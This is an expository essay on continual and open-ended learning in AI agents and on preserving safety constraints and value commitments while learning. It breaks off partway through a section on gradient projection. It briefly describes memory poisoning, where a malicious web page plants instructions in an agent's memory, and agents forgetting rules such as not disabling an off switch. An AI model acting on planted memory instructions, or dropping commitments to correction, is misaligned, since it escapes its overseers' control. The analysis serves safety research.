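# Open-ended and lifelong learning in artificial agents, and whether learning under preserved constraints can support it

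## Learning that continues for a lifetime, and what it means to preserve a constraint

Lifelong learning in artificial intelligence, which many researchers call continual learning, is learning from a changing stream of experience while keeping the earlier abilities that are still useful. Open-ended learning aims instead for learning that has no final task and never reaches a level of skill where nothing useful is left to learn. Most AI systems in use do neither, because their developers train them and then release them in a fixed form.

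### How a network learns, and why it usually stops

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. It takes an input, such as a picture or a sentence, in the form of numbers, then multiplies and adds them according to its weights to produce an output. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Training moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

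An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, chooses its actions by a rule called a policy. In modern agents, a network usually computes the policy. A reward is a number that scores how well an action turned out. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to increase the total reward.

In almost all applications, developers update a network's weights in a training phase and hold them constant once the network is in use, according to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). A chatbot with frozen weights can't learn from a user's correction the way it learned during training, because the correction doesn't change the weights. Some chatbots seem to remember their users because the product keeps notes from past chats in a separate database and looks them up when needed, as *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article in Transformer, explains.

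Continuing to train a network whenever new data arrive usually works badly, because the new data have either too much effect or too little. Dohare and colleagues report that the most common way to add a lot of new data has been to discard the old network and train a new one from scratch on all the data. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes the same practice in industry. Developers can spend less by mixing old data with the new, or by training a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen ones, though according to Transformer the extra weights suit small updates and not large changes of skill.

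### Lifelong learning and open-ended learning are different things

*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) sets three conditions for a lifelong learner. It must learn from a changing stream of new and recurring tasks. Its experience must make it better at the next task, whether new or familiar. It must also be able to continue for an arbitrarily long time on limited memory and computing time, which rules out storing everything and retraining on all of it.

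Lifelong learning does not require perfect recall. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* defines the goal as maximizing average reward over an unlimited future with limited computing power. On that view, an agent loses nothing by forgetting information that never becomes relevant again, such as a delivery robot's floor plan of a building that has been demolished.

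An agent can be a lifelong learner without being open-ended. For example, a heating controller might learn to run a building in winter, then in summer, and keep both skills, but after a few years it would have nothing left to learn. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* that an agent can switch forever among a finite set of policies without producing anything new.

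An agent can also be open-ended without retaining what it learns. A program might learn to play a newly invented board game well every week, and in doing so forget how to play the previous week's game. It would never run out of things to learn, but it would accumulate nothing. For this reason, Sigaud and colleagues treat retention as a separate property that a designer has to add to open-endedness.

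Endless novelty can also be trivial. One of their examples is an agent whose goal is to count to N, for larger and larger N. There are infinitely many such goals, but an agent that already knows how to count learns nothing useful from them. Formal definitions of open-endedness therefore have to specify who judges what is new, and by what standard.

Lifelong learning and open-ended learning have partly separate histories. Ring (1994), in *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, described continual learning as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind", with each skill built on earlier ones. This is closer to what people now call open-ended learning. Thrun (1995), in *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, used "lifelong" for a learner that faces a stream of tasks, and found in object recognition that knowledge from earlier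 tasks let it generalise better from less data. Thrun and Mitchell (1995), in *Lifelong Robot Learning*, tried the idea on a mobile robot that had to find its way around unknown buildings and fetch things. Open-endedness came largely from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. By the early 2000s, researchers in that field were asking what makes an evolving population keep producing novel forms, when most simulations settled into a fixed point or a cycle. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called Lifelong Learning Machines in 2017 and chose its research teams the next year, according to DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018). The teams built learners for simulated cars, drones, indoor robots, open-world exploration and the strategy game StarCraft. The programme, now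 complete, aimed for systems that learn while they operate, do not forget, and "are subject to safety limits", according to DARPA's *Lifelong Learning Machines*. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, list ten properties they want in a lifelong learning agent and know of no published evaluation in which a single agent has all ten.

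### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of an earlier ability caused by learning something new. The word "catastrophic" goes back to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who in 1989 taught a small network to add one to single digits and then to add two. After a single round of training on adding two, the network could no longer add one. Van de Ven and colleagues stress that the same network can learn both tasks if the trainer mixes the examples, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

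A network with only two weights, a and b, can show the mechanism. Its output for an input (x, y) is ax + by. The old task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1). Any weights with a + b = 2 solve it, and training that starts with both weights at zero reaches a = 1, b = 1. The new task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0), which requires a = 3 and allows any b. The gradient of the new loss is therefore zero for b, so training raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1. The output on the old task is now 4 instead of 2. The weights a = 3, b = −1 would solve both tasks, but training missed them because the new loss contained no information about the old task.

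Loss of plasticity is a separate fault, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new after long training. Dohare and colleagues showed this by training networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The tasks didn't get harder, but networks under standard training did worse and worse on them, and after 2,000 tasks they were learning no better than a simple linear model. Forgetting can't explain this decline, because nobody was testing the networks on earlier pairs.

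Methods that reduce forgetting tend to make learning harder, a tension researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. The two-weight network shows it too. Suppose the trainer minimizes the squared error on the new task plus a penalty equal to the sum of the squared changes in the weights from their old values. Training now stops at a = 2, b = 1. The output is 3 where the old task requires 2, and 2 where the new task requires 3. The network has half forgotten the old task and half learned the new one, and a heavier penalty would only reduce the error on the old task by increasing it on the new one.

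An agent can look perfectly stable because it has stopped updating. Meinert and colleagues warn about this and about two other ways of looking stable: replaying all past experience and keeping a separate model for every task. These two methods prevent forgetting, but they need storage or computation that grows without limit.

### What an agent may have to preserve

Competence at old tasks is the simplest thing to preserve because it is simple to check. The developer keeps a set of old test questions and sees whether the score has dropped. The developer may also be glad to give up competence at a task that no longer exists, since this frees capacity for other tasks.

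Limits on behaviour are conditions on how an agent acts, whatever task it is doing. For example, a robot arm must stay below a certain speed near people, or a coding agent must not delete files outside its project. A developer can often state such a limit as a number, such as a maximum rate of unsafe acts. A good record on old tasks is poor evidence that the limits still hold, because an agent that has learned to work faster by skipping a safety check may well score higher than before on every task it knows. For a physical machine, a limit usually has to hold during learning too, when the agent is trying things out.

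Commitments about values are harder to state and much harder to check. Examples include telling the truth when a lie would go unnoticed and accepting correction from the people responsible for the system. These commitments are supposed to apply even in situations nobody foresaw, so a finite test can only sample the cases they cover. Designers often intend them to hold for the agent's whole lifetime, and here "core commitment" means any constraint on behaviour or values that is intended to last that long. Continued learning makes checking even harder. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, pointed out that if a model keeps learning after release, the safety tests from before release may no longer be valid.

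### Learning in weights and learning in text

An agent can learn without changing its weights. Many agents are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. What such an agent does depends on both its weights and its context, which is all the text it receives as input at that moment. The context can include instructions, files and notes from earlier sessions. In the usual cycle, as described in *Route to Remember* (2026), the system extracts key points from a conversation as plain sentences, writes them to storage, retrieves the relevant ones when a new query arrives, and inserts them into the prompt. A self-evolving agent is one that changes its own weights, memory, instructions, tools or code in response to experience, and at present much of that change happens in text.

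In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) think that storing notes is something less than learning. They compare it to writing a lesson in a diary, which helps only if the writer later opens the diary and recognises that the situation is similar. Someone who has absorbed the lesson has it everywhere. An agent may accumulate thousands of notes on its own errors, but each session still starts from the same frozen model.

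They back this up with a calculation. Suppose that a field has k basic concepts and that each question combines two of them, which gives N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. An agent with a frozen model answers correctly if its notes contain the pair. If they don't, it has to work the answer out from similar cases, and it succeeds at most a fraction α of the time. With n pairs in the notes, its accuracy is at most n/N + (1 − n/N)α. To reach a target accuracy t it therefore needs

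n ≥ N(t − α)/(1 − α).

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If α is 60% and the target is 90%, the agent must store at least 3,713 of them. A learner that updates its weights could need far fewer examples if a simple rule generates the answers and the learner can represent that rule.

The argument depends on α. If the model can infer the rule from a handful of notes, α reaches the target and the gap disappears, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments they review don't consistently favour either text or weights. Retrieved text does particularly well for new facts, while one comparison favours weights when lessons have to transfer to unfamiliar types of question. Stronger models are presumably better at inferring rules from notes, so the argument probably loses some force as models improve. *Position* (2026), a paper on modular memory, proposes storing experience as text first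 and moving it gradually into the weights.

People can read a constraint stored as text, edit it and restore an earlier version, but they can't read a billion weights in any comparable sense. Text is also easy to lose, however. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites measurements by Zahn and Chana in which an agent's memory lost 60% of its facts when the system compacted it to save space, and constraints on behaviour disappeared without warning. An agent that writes untrusted material into its own memory can also pick up new instructions, so one malicious web page can affect every later session. Freezing an agent's weights therefore does not necessarily preserve its behaviour.

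### Learning under preserved constraints

Constraint-preserving learning accepts only updates that keep the stated constraints satisfied, exactly or approximately. It is an umbrella term, not an established method. It covers penalties on changes to important weights, training steps restricted to directions that leave old outputs unchanged, safety filters on robots, and tests that a self-modifying agent must pass before a change takes effect. A hard constraint may never be broken, while a soft constraint must hold on average or is enforced with a penalty. An agent's feasible set is the set of all its versions that satisfy every constraint.

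Suppose the constraint on the two-weight network is that its output for (1, 1) stays at 2. The feasible set is the line a + b = 2. Training that moves only along this line goes from a = 1, b = 1 to a = 3, b = −1, where the network performs the new task perfectly without forgetting the old one. The penalty on moving the weights did much worse because it protected the old weights, when only the old output mattered. Some of the conflict between stability and plasticity therefore comes from constraining the weights instead of the outputs.

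Suppose the new task also becomes a constraint. The feasible set then shrinks to a single point, a = 3, b = −1. If a third task requires the output 5 for the input (0, 1), the network would need b = 5, which the constraints rule out. If the third task instead requires the output 4 for the input (2, 2), the network can already do it. How quickly constraints reduce what the network can still learn depends on how many there are and how far later tasks agree with earlier ones.

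Real networks have far more weights than this, and real constraints usually allow some tolerance, so they can learn more than two tasks before running out of room. But an agent that is supposed to learn without end will meet more tasks than any fixed number of weights can hold exactly. Whether it can keep learning forever under such constraints may well depend on what it has to preserve. If every new skill becomes a constraint, the number of constraints grows for as long as the agent learns, while a designer's list of core commitments could stay the same length for the agent's whole life.

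## Theory: when learning can continue without end, and what it asks of an agent

Researchers have proposed at least four formal definitions of learning without end, and a constraint that ends learning under one can allow it to continue under another.

### Producing something new

Sigaud and colleagues call a process open-ended for an observer if, at every moment, it has yet to produce something the observer will find new. They require only this property. Earlier accounts included others, such as autonomy, curiosity or the ability to form abstractions, and Sigaud and colleagues thought that combining them obscured what was distinctive about open-endedness. They then apply the definition to agents that pursue goals, using it to describe problems in which an agent can learn a growing repertoire of skills for reaching new goals.

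This condition is weak because it doesn't specify how often new goals must appear, so one per century would satisfy it. It also leaves open what the observer counts as new. On a naive reading, where any difference counts, a television showing static qualifies because no two frames are the same.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, wanted to exclude the static. In their definition, an observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, which might be aircraft designs, game strategies or successive versions of an agent. The observer tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system has to meet two conditions:

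- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is on its way.
- Learnability: L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the sequence always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

Television static fails on novelty because, once the observer has worked out that every pixel is random, all future frames are equally unpredictable. A television that keeps jumping to an unrelated channel fails on learnability because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

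Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues describe a person reading Wikipedia articles in order from simple to complex. The sequence is open-ended for that reader until their memory is full. After that the reader starts to forget, and someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder, despite having read more.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept surprising human observers for about a month of training. Then the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits in the tasks and in the size of the network, and call such a system finitely open-ended. They also consider AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, open-ended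 even though it plays only one board game, because it kept finding strategies that could beat people who had studied its earlier ones.

### Never settling down

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that doesn't depend on novelty. They treat an agent as a search through a set of basic behaviours, such as all the policies that one network could compute with different weights. After each new experience, a learning rule picks one of these behaviours. The search can stop if, in at least one possible course of events, the agent ends up acting for ever as one fixed behaviour would. A problem calls for continual reinforcement learning if none of the best available agents ever stops searching. In their view, mastering Go is not such a problem, since an agent that has mastered the game can stop learning.

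Whether an agent has stopped learning depends on which behaviours the researcher treats as basic. Suppose an agent turns left on odd days and right on even days. If the basic behaviours are "always left" and "always right", the agent never settles on one, so it counts as learning forever. If the set also includes "alternate", the agent settled on that behaviour on the first day. Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent there are infinitely many sets of basic behaviours that could generate it, so a claim that an agent never stops learning means little unless the set is specified. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, a 2026 paper that builds on their work, makes the same point with a more realistic learner, which keeps adjusting the size of its own training steps so that they never shrink to zero and its weights never stop changing.

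The alternating agent never produces anything new, which Sigaud and colleagues saw as the weakness of endlessly switching among a finite set of policies. The idea of never settling on one policy is still useful in a changing world, where an agent may have to keep adapting just to maintain its performance.

### Measuring learning by the information it requires

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can produce novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. For example, a robot could invent ever more elaborate dances on its way to the charging station. Spectators would learn each style and still be surprised by the next, but the robot would reach the charger no sooner.

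Hughes and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that the observer's measure of error determines what counts as interesting. An observer who measures only arrival times would find nothing new in the dances. But novelty and learnability are both about prediction, so a robot whose arrival times kept getting worse in new and learnable ways could still count as open-ended. I think the objection stands for anyone who cares about what the agent can do.

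Zhu and Van Roy's alternative uses bandits, among the simplest problems in which an agent learns by acting. In each round the agent chooses an action and receives a reward, and its choice does not affect the next round. The rewards depend on an unknown quantity θ, which the agent can learn about only by trying actions.

The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to choose actions with an expected reward of at least ρ:

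B(ρ) = the minimum of I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ.

(Strictly, it is an infimum, since an exact minimum may not exist.) The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how much the chosen action A depends on θ. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

For example, suppose one of eight levers gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An agent that pulls levers at random gets 1/8 on average and needs no information. To get 1 every time, it must know which lever gives the reward, which takes ln 8 ≈ 2.1 nats, or 3 bits, of information. If we add a ninth lever that the agent already knows gives 0.9, the agent can get 0.9 without learning anything, so a high reward alone is not evidence of learning.

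Zhu and Van Roy test for open-endedness by converting the expected reward an agent earns in each round to its bit-equivalent and averaging the result over the first T rounds. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. An agent achieves open-ended learning if its own average grows at least that fast.

Any environment with a finite number of actions fails, because however complicated θ may be, the agent only has to pick one item from a list, and picking one of n items takes at most ln n nats. With 1,000 actions, the limit is 6.9 nats. This limit holds however much the agent learns. Suppose each action is pulling a lever that always gives the same reward, some number between 0 and 1. A single pull reveals that number to infinitely many decimal places, which is an infinite amount of information, but almost all of it is useless for choosing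 a lever.

Infinitely many actions are not enough either. Suppose infinitely many levers have independent payoffs drawn from the same distribution. After T rounds the agent has tried at most T of them, and the untried ones are all alike to it, so its average bit-equivalent is at most ln T. This bound grows forever, but after a million rounds it is only 13.8 nats. Growth is this slow because knowledge of one lever doesn't help with any other, and the agent can't combine the benefits of knowing several levers when it pulls only one at a time.

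### The insatiable bandit

The environment that passes, which Zhu and Van Roy call the insatiable linear bandit, lets an agent accumulate knowledge. It works like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. In each round the agent turns on any finite number of switches, and its reward is the sum of their values plus random noise.

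About 16% of the switches have a positive value. Turning on an untested switch loses 1 on average, but an agent that knew the values of m switches could turn on only the ones with positive values and gain about 0.083m per round. There are always more switches to learn about. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information, so an agent whose rewards keep rising must be using more and more knowledge.

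Standard methods fail in this bandit in two ways. In Thompson sampling, a common method, the agent randomly draws one guess about the hidden values that fits its experience, then acts as if the guess were true. Here every guess includes infinitely many attractive switches that the agent has never tested, and no permitted action turns them all on. If the designer restricts the method to the first M switches, the expected reward falls without limit as the designer increases M, because the agent keeps gambling on untested switches. If M stays fixed, the agent does well for a while, but its average bit-equivalent can never exceed M ln 2.

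An agent can succeed by starting with a few switches and continuing to widen the range. In Zhu and Van Roy's proof, the agent works in periods that double in length (1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on), and in each period it considers a number of switches roughly proportional to the period's length. Its average reward then grows in proportion to time. They also prove that no agent's average bit-equivalent can grow faster than linearly, so this agent's rate is the best possible up to a constant factor.

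The environment is still open-ended in a variant that compresses every reward into the range from 0 to 1, so unlimited rewards are not essential. An agent's reward gets ever closer to 1, and each time the remaining gap shrinks tenfold, the lower bound on the information the agent needs rises by 4.6 nats.

### What a constraint leaves open

The effect of constraints on this bandit follows from Zhu and Van Roy's theorems, but they do not discuss it, so the analysis below is an inference from their results.

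Suppose a safety rule requires switches 1 to 1,000 to stay off for ever. Infinitely many switches remain, and their hidden values follow the same distribution as before. Renumbering the remaining switches from 1 gives the original problem, so the constrained problem is still open-ended and an agent can still learn at a linear rate. The same is true if the rule instead forbids turning on any even-numbered switch.

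Now suppose the rule instead allows only the first 20 switches. The agent has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible actions, so its average bit-equivalent can never exceed 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats. Learning about a million actions may take the agent a long time, but the amount it can usefully learn is finite.

A rule that permits every switch, but only one at a time, turns the problem into the one with infinitely many independent levers, where the ceiling is ln T. After a million rounds that ceiling is 13.8 nats, slightly less than the 20-switch rule allows, even though the one-at-a-time rule looks much milder.

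Each of these rules forbids infinitely many actions, so the amount a rule forbids is a poor guide to its effect. What a constraint leaves open matters more than whether there is one. Prohibitions on particular things can leave an endless supply of other things to learn, but a finite list of permitted things can't. A limit on combining skills can restrict learning nearly as much as a short list, because new knowledge then replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it.

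Only limited conclusions follow from this example. Zhu and Van Roy's definition covers only bandits, and they leave for future work the environments that change or respond to the agent's actions. Their switches are also independent of one another, so forbidding one loses only the reward from that switch. But real skills depend on each other. A laboratory agent barred from using one reagent may be unable to make any product whose synthesis requires it. The rule in the example is also a simple filter on actions, which anyone can check by looking at the switches, whereas nobody knows how to write "do not deceive people" as a list of switches.

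Unlike a real agent, the successful agent also has a schedule from its designer for widening its range, and room to store estimates for an ever-growing number of switches.

### Ten properties of a lifelong agent

Agents outside bandit problems need much more than a widening range of options. The ten properties that Meinert and colleagues want in a continual reinforcement learner fall into three groups, by the kind of evidence that would establish them.

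| Group | Property | What the agent has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test conditions | Task-free, non-episodic online learning | Learn while in use, in one unbroken life, with no resets and no signal that the task has changed |
| Resources and organisation | Bounded adaptive capacity | Stay within stated limits on storage, model size and computation, and choose what to keep and what to release |
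| | Adaptive hierarchical computation | Spend little computation on easy problems and more on hard ones, and extend its own hierarchy of reusable steps |
| | Active sensing | Decide what to look at and how closely |
| Behaviour | Sustainable stability and plasticity | Keep useful abilities while staying able to learn, revise and relearn |
| | Persistent memory and long-range credit | Recall information long after acquiring it, and trace late consequences back to the actions that caused them |
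| | Reward-independent learning and transfer | Pick up knowledge before any reward depends on it, and use it when one does |
| | Predictive world modelling and reasoning | Predict where possible actions would lead, and correct the predictions when the world changes |
| | Outcome trade-offs | Weigh delays, competing goals and rare disasters, and revise the weighing as priorities change |
| | Concurrent hierarchical planning | Build plans from reusable parts and keep several of them going at once |

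The test conditions come first because most experiments give an agent help that it would not get in the real world, so an agent that does well in them may do badly elsewhere. A reset to the starting position undoes the agent's mistakes and replaces whatever it used up. With a signal that a new task has begun, the agent knows when to store what it has learned.

Meinert and colleagues know of no agent with all ten, but some come close on part of the list. An agent called PT-DQN learned through one uninterrupted run in a simulated world where the rewards changed without warning. It combines a slow-changing estimate of how good each action is with a fast-changing correction. However, the experiment was finite and tested only a narrow kind of control. CLEAR, a method that replays old experience, let an agent learn a new task about as quickly late in training as early on, while keeping most of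 its earlier skills. But the simulated world had resets and only a few tasks. Meinert and colleagues also found useful components for learning with bounded capacity, but no full demonstration of it.

This gap in the evidence doesn't prove that such an agent is impossible. The benchmarks they reviewed test different parts of the list, so it would be hard to show that one agent has all ten properties. They also describe their list as opinionated, and consider having all ten neither necessary nor sufficient for being a continual learner.

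Nothing on the list protects an agent's commitments. "Sustainable stability" protects abilities that are still useful, but a commitment isn't an ability. "Outcome trade-offs" comes closer, but it requires the agent to revise its priorities as conditions change, which a core commitment is meant to prevent.

Meinert and colleagues do recommend an explicit constraint over a large penalty in one case, when an agent must avoid an outcome no matter how far in the future it might occur. Many reinforcement learners discount the future, multiplying a reward or penalty d steps away by γ^d, where γ is slightly below 1. Such an agent will accept an immediate benefit B that leads to a guaranteed later penalty C whenever B > γ^d C. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 1,000 steps, the multiplier is about 0.00004, so the agent would take a benefit of 1 now even if it led to a penalty of 20,000 later. A designer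 could raise the penalty, but the right figure depends on the delay, which may be unknown.

### An agent smaller than its world

In many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent everything that would be useful to know. The computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call this the big world hypothesis. The agent therefore has to choose "what to keep and what to release" and rely on approximations that it keeps changing.

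*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Saurabh Kumar, Henrik Marklund and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that predicts electricity prices in a world with only two seasons, each with its own fixed pattern. A large agent learns both patterns and then has nothing left to learn. A small agent has room for only one, so it does best to relearn the winter pattern each winter and the summer pattern each summer, forever. Since the world is the same in both cases, the small agent's limited capacity is what makes its learning problem endless by Abel and colleagues' definition.

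Kumar and colleagues describe the agent's memory as a state, which the agent updates after every observation and which can hold only so much information. Even a running average of coin tosses outgrows such a memory eventually, because the number of possible averages rises with the number of tosses. For an agent that makes the best possible predictions from what it has stored, they prove that the remaining error splits exactly into two parts:

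- Forgetting: useful information that the agent once had, dropped in an update, and can't recover from what it has seen since.
- Implasticity: useful information in a new observation that the agent failed to take in and hasn't been able to pick up from later ones.

They illustrate the split with an agent that tracks one drifting quantity. The agent holds an estimate U, and after each noisy reading Y it changes U to U + α(Y − U), where α is the step size. When they limited how much information U could carry, a larger α mostly increased forgetting and reduced implasticity. The best α was smaller when the quantity drifted more slowly, since old readings then stayed useful for longer. The agent could shift error between forgetting and implasticity, but with limited memory it couldn't remove both.

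Combining this with Zhu and Van Roy's definition leads to a stricter conclusion, again an inference that neither paper draws. If an agent's memory holds at most C nats, its actions can't reflect more than C nats of information about the world. Its bit-equivalent therefore never exceeds C, and no agent of fixed size can pass Zhu and Van Roy's test, with or without safety constraints. The ceiling may be very high. A network with a billion 16-bit weights could in principle hold about 11 billion nats, although Kumar and colleagues expect real networks to use only a fraction of their capacity to store what they have learned. In a changing world, an agent at its ceiling could still learn forever in Abel's sense, by replacing old knowledge with new.

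Any agent that runs long enough has to forget, so it must choose what to keep. Kumar and colleagues propose keeping whatever will earn the most reward in future, which works well for skills. They point out that even forgetting a skill that will be needed again may be fine if the agent can relearn it quickly, as an engineer can relearn a half-forgotten programming language for a year-long project.

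Expected reward is a poor standard for deciding which commitments an agent should retain. A rule against disabling the off switch may go for years without affecting a decision, so by that standard it seems not worth keeping. Relearning the rule later doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may discover that it has forgotten the rule only by breaking it. Average reward over an unlimited future is also unaffected by any finite run of bad steps, so a disaster from which the agent fully recovers would not lower it.

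A designer who wants a commitment to last therefore has to reserve room for it, separate from whatever else the agent might remember. The designer can try to do this by penalizing changes to important weights, limiting the direction of training steps, or storing the commitment as text outside the network. The text takes very little space. A 50,000-word statement of principles is about 2.4 million bits uncompressed, or 0.015% of the size of the billion-weight network. By this estimate, an agent has room for a fixed list of commitments but not for a constraint for every new skill.

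An agent can easily store a rule and keep it unchanged for life, but it has to keep learning in order to apply it. To follow a rule against deceiving customers, for example, an agent has to know what its customers believe and what would mislead them, and this changes with every new product and every new way of selling it. If a designer protected the rule by freezing all the knowledge behind it, the agent would gradually lose the ability to recognise when it was breaking the rule.

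## Theory: what learning under constraints can guarantee

Most of the theory treats lifelong learning as constrained optimisation, which means minimising one quantity while keeping others within limits. Write w for all the weights of a network and Lₖ(w) for its loss on task k. When task t arrives, the learner has to

minimise Lₜ(w), subject to Lₖ(w) ≤ cₖ for every earlier task k.

The limit cₖ can be the network's loss on task k when it finished learning that task, so that performance on the task must not get worse, or it can be looser. Under the stricter limit, the two-weight network could train only along the line a + b = 2. For larger networks, theorists have worked out when a solution that meets all the limits exists, what a learner must remember to find it, and how far methods that use less memory or computation fall short.

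### The Ideal Continual Learner

A learner that never forgets is easy to define. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, describe one that keeps track of every setting of the weights that is still perfect, instead of just one:

1. Start with K₀, the set of all possible weights.
2. On task 1, find all the weights in K₀ with the lowest possible loss on that task. Call this set K₁.
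3. On each later task t, find all the weights in Kₜ₋₁ with the lowest loss on task t. Call this set Kₜ.

In the two-weight network, K₁ is the line a + b = 2 and K₂ is the single point a = 3, b = −1.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that some single setting of the weights is optimal for every task. Peng and colleagues prove that Kₜ is then exactly the set of weights that are optimal for all of the first t tasks. This is because the learner never discards a shared optimum, so it can still reach the best possible loss on task t while searching only inside Kₜ₋₁. Under the same assumption, the procedure finds the same weights as training on all the tasks together, so learning them one at a time doesn't reduce performance.

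If the assumption fails, the learner can get stuck. Suppose the network predicts a price, and the correct output for (1, 1) rises from 2 to 3. The new task requires a + b = 3, a line parallel to the old one. Every point on the old line has the same error on the new task, so K₂ is the same as K₁ and the learner keeps predicting the old price. Peng and colleagues describe such a learner as obsessed with the past. It can't learn the new price until someone removes the outdated constraint.

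They call the learner ideal because nobody can compute these sets for a real neural network. The learner is practical for linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, as in the two-weight network. It stores one solution and a list of the directions in which the weights can move without changing any old output. A new task can only remove directions from the list, so storage never grows. In their other example, which resembles a simple two-layer network, the learner adds weights whenever a task contains something the existing weights don't cover.

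The same mathematics covers limits on behaviour. If cₖ comes from the application instead of from old tasks, the problem is called constrained learning, which researchers already use for safety and fairness requirements. For example, Lₖ could be an agent's rate of unsafe acts and cₖ the highest rate its designer will accept.

It is less natural to assume a shared optimum here, because the best weights for a task may well violate the safety limit. The learner can then achieve only the best performance that the limit allows.

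### What perfect retention costs

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, allow any yes-or-no test of whether the network is good enough at a task, such as an average error below some threshold, and don't assume that the tasks share a solution. Each task has a set of weight settings that pass its test, and a learner that never forgets must keep its weights in the overlap of the sets for all tasks so far.

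Finding a point in the overlap is at least as hard as deciding whether there is an overlap. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this decision is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They illustrate this with a linear model that must predict every training example to within a tolerance ε. Each training example puts two linear inequalities on the weights, so the weights that satisfy all of these form a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

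This example doesn't seem to support their conclusion. A learner that has stored the inequalities can find a point that satisfies all of them by linear programming, which is fast even for large problems. The claim is more plausible for neural networks, whose sets of good weights have far more complicated shapes. Peng and colleagues avoid the decision by assuming that the sets overlap.

The result about memory is more useful. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a learner that never forgets must be able to reconstruct at least one example of every kind of solution that works for all the tasks so far. Two solutions are of the same kind if they work for exactly the same possible tasks. The learner needs these examples because the next task could require any of the solutions that still work. Suppose the learner in the two-weight network stores only that a = 1, b = 1 solved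 the old task. When the new task requires a = 3, the learner can't work out from that memory that b = −1 would keep the old output correct.

They call this perfect memory, but it doesn't always require keeping all the data. In linear regression, the list of free directions is enough. Neural networks have no such summary, and storing examples is the obvious substitute. Knoblauch and colleagues think this explains why replay was more reliable than penalties in earlier comparisons. Stored examples let the learner roughly reconstruct which weights still work, while a penalty relies on a guess about where those weights are. Peng and colleagues also prove that, if a shared solution exists, the total loss of a network trained with replay exceeds the best possible by at most an amount that shrinks as the learner stores more examples per task.

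### Projecting the gradient

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, a method that checks each training step against examples stored from old tasks. Let g be the gradient of the new loss and gₖ the gradient of the loss on the examples stored from old task k. A plain training step moves the weights by −ηg, where η is a small learning rate. To first order, this changes the loss on task k's examples by −η(g · gₖ), so the loss rises if the dot product is negative. In that case, GEM replaces g with the closest vector p for which p · gₖ ≥ 0 for every old task. To first order, the new step may lower the losses on the stored examples but can't raise them.

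With a single old task, the replacement is

p = g − [(g · gₖ)/(gₖ · gₖ)] gₖ.

For example, take a network with two weights, a new gradient g = (1, −2) and a protected gradient of (1, 1). Their dot product is 1 − 2 = −1, so a plain step would harm the old task. The formula gives p = (1, −2) + ½(1, 1) = (1.5, −1.5), which has zero dot product with the protected gradient, so the old loss doesn't change to first order. The new loss falls at a rate of g · p = 4.5, only 10% slower than the plain step's rate of g · g = 5.

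If we add a second protected gradient, (−1, 1), a permitted step (x, y) must satisfy x + y ≥ 0 and −x + y ≥ 0, so y must be at least |x|. The new loss falls at a rate of x − 2y, which is negative for every permitted step except (0, 0). Any nonzero step that harms neither old task therefore makes the new task worse, so GEM's projection is zero and learning stops.

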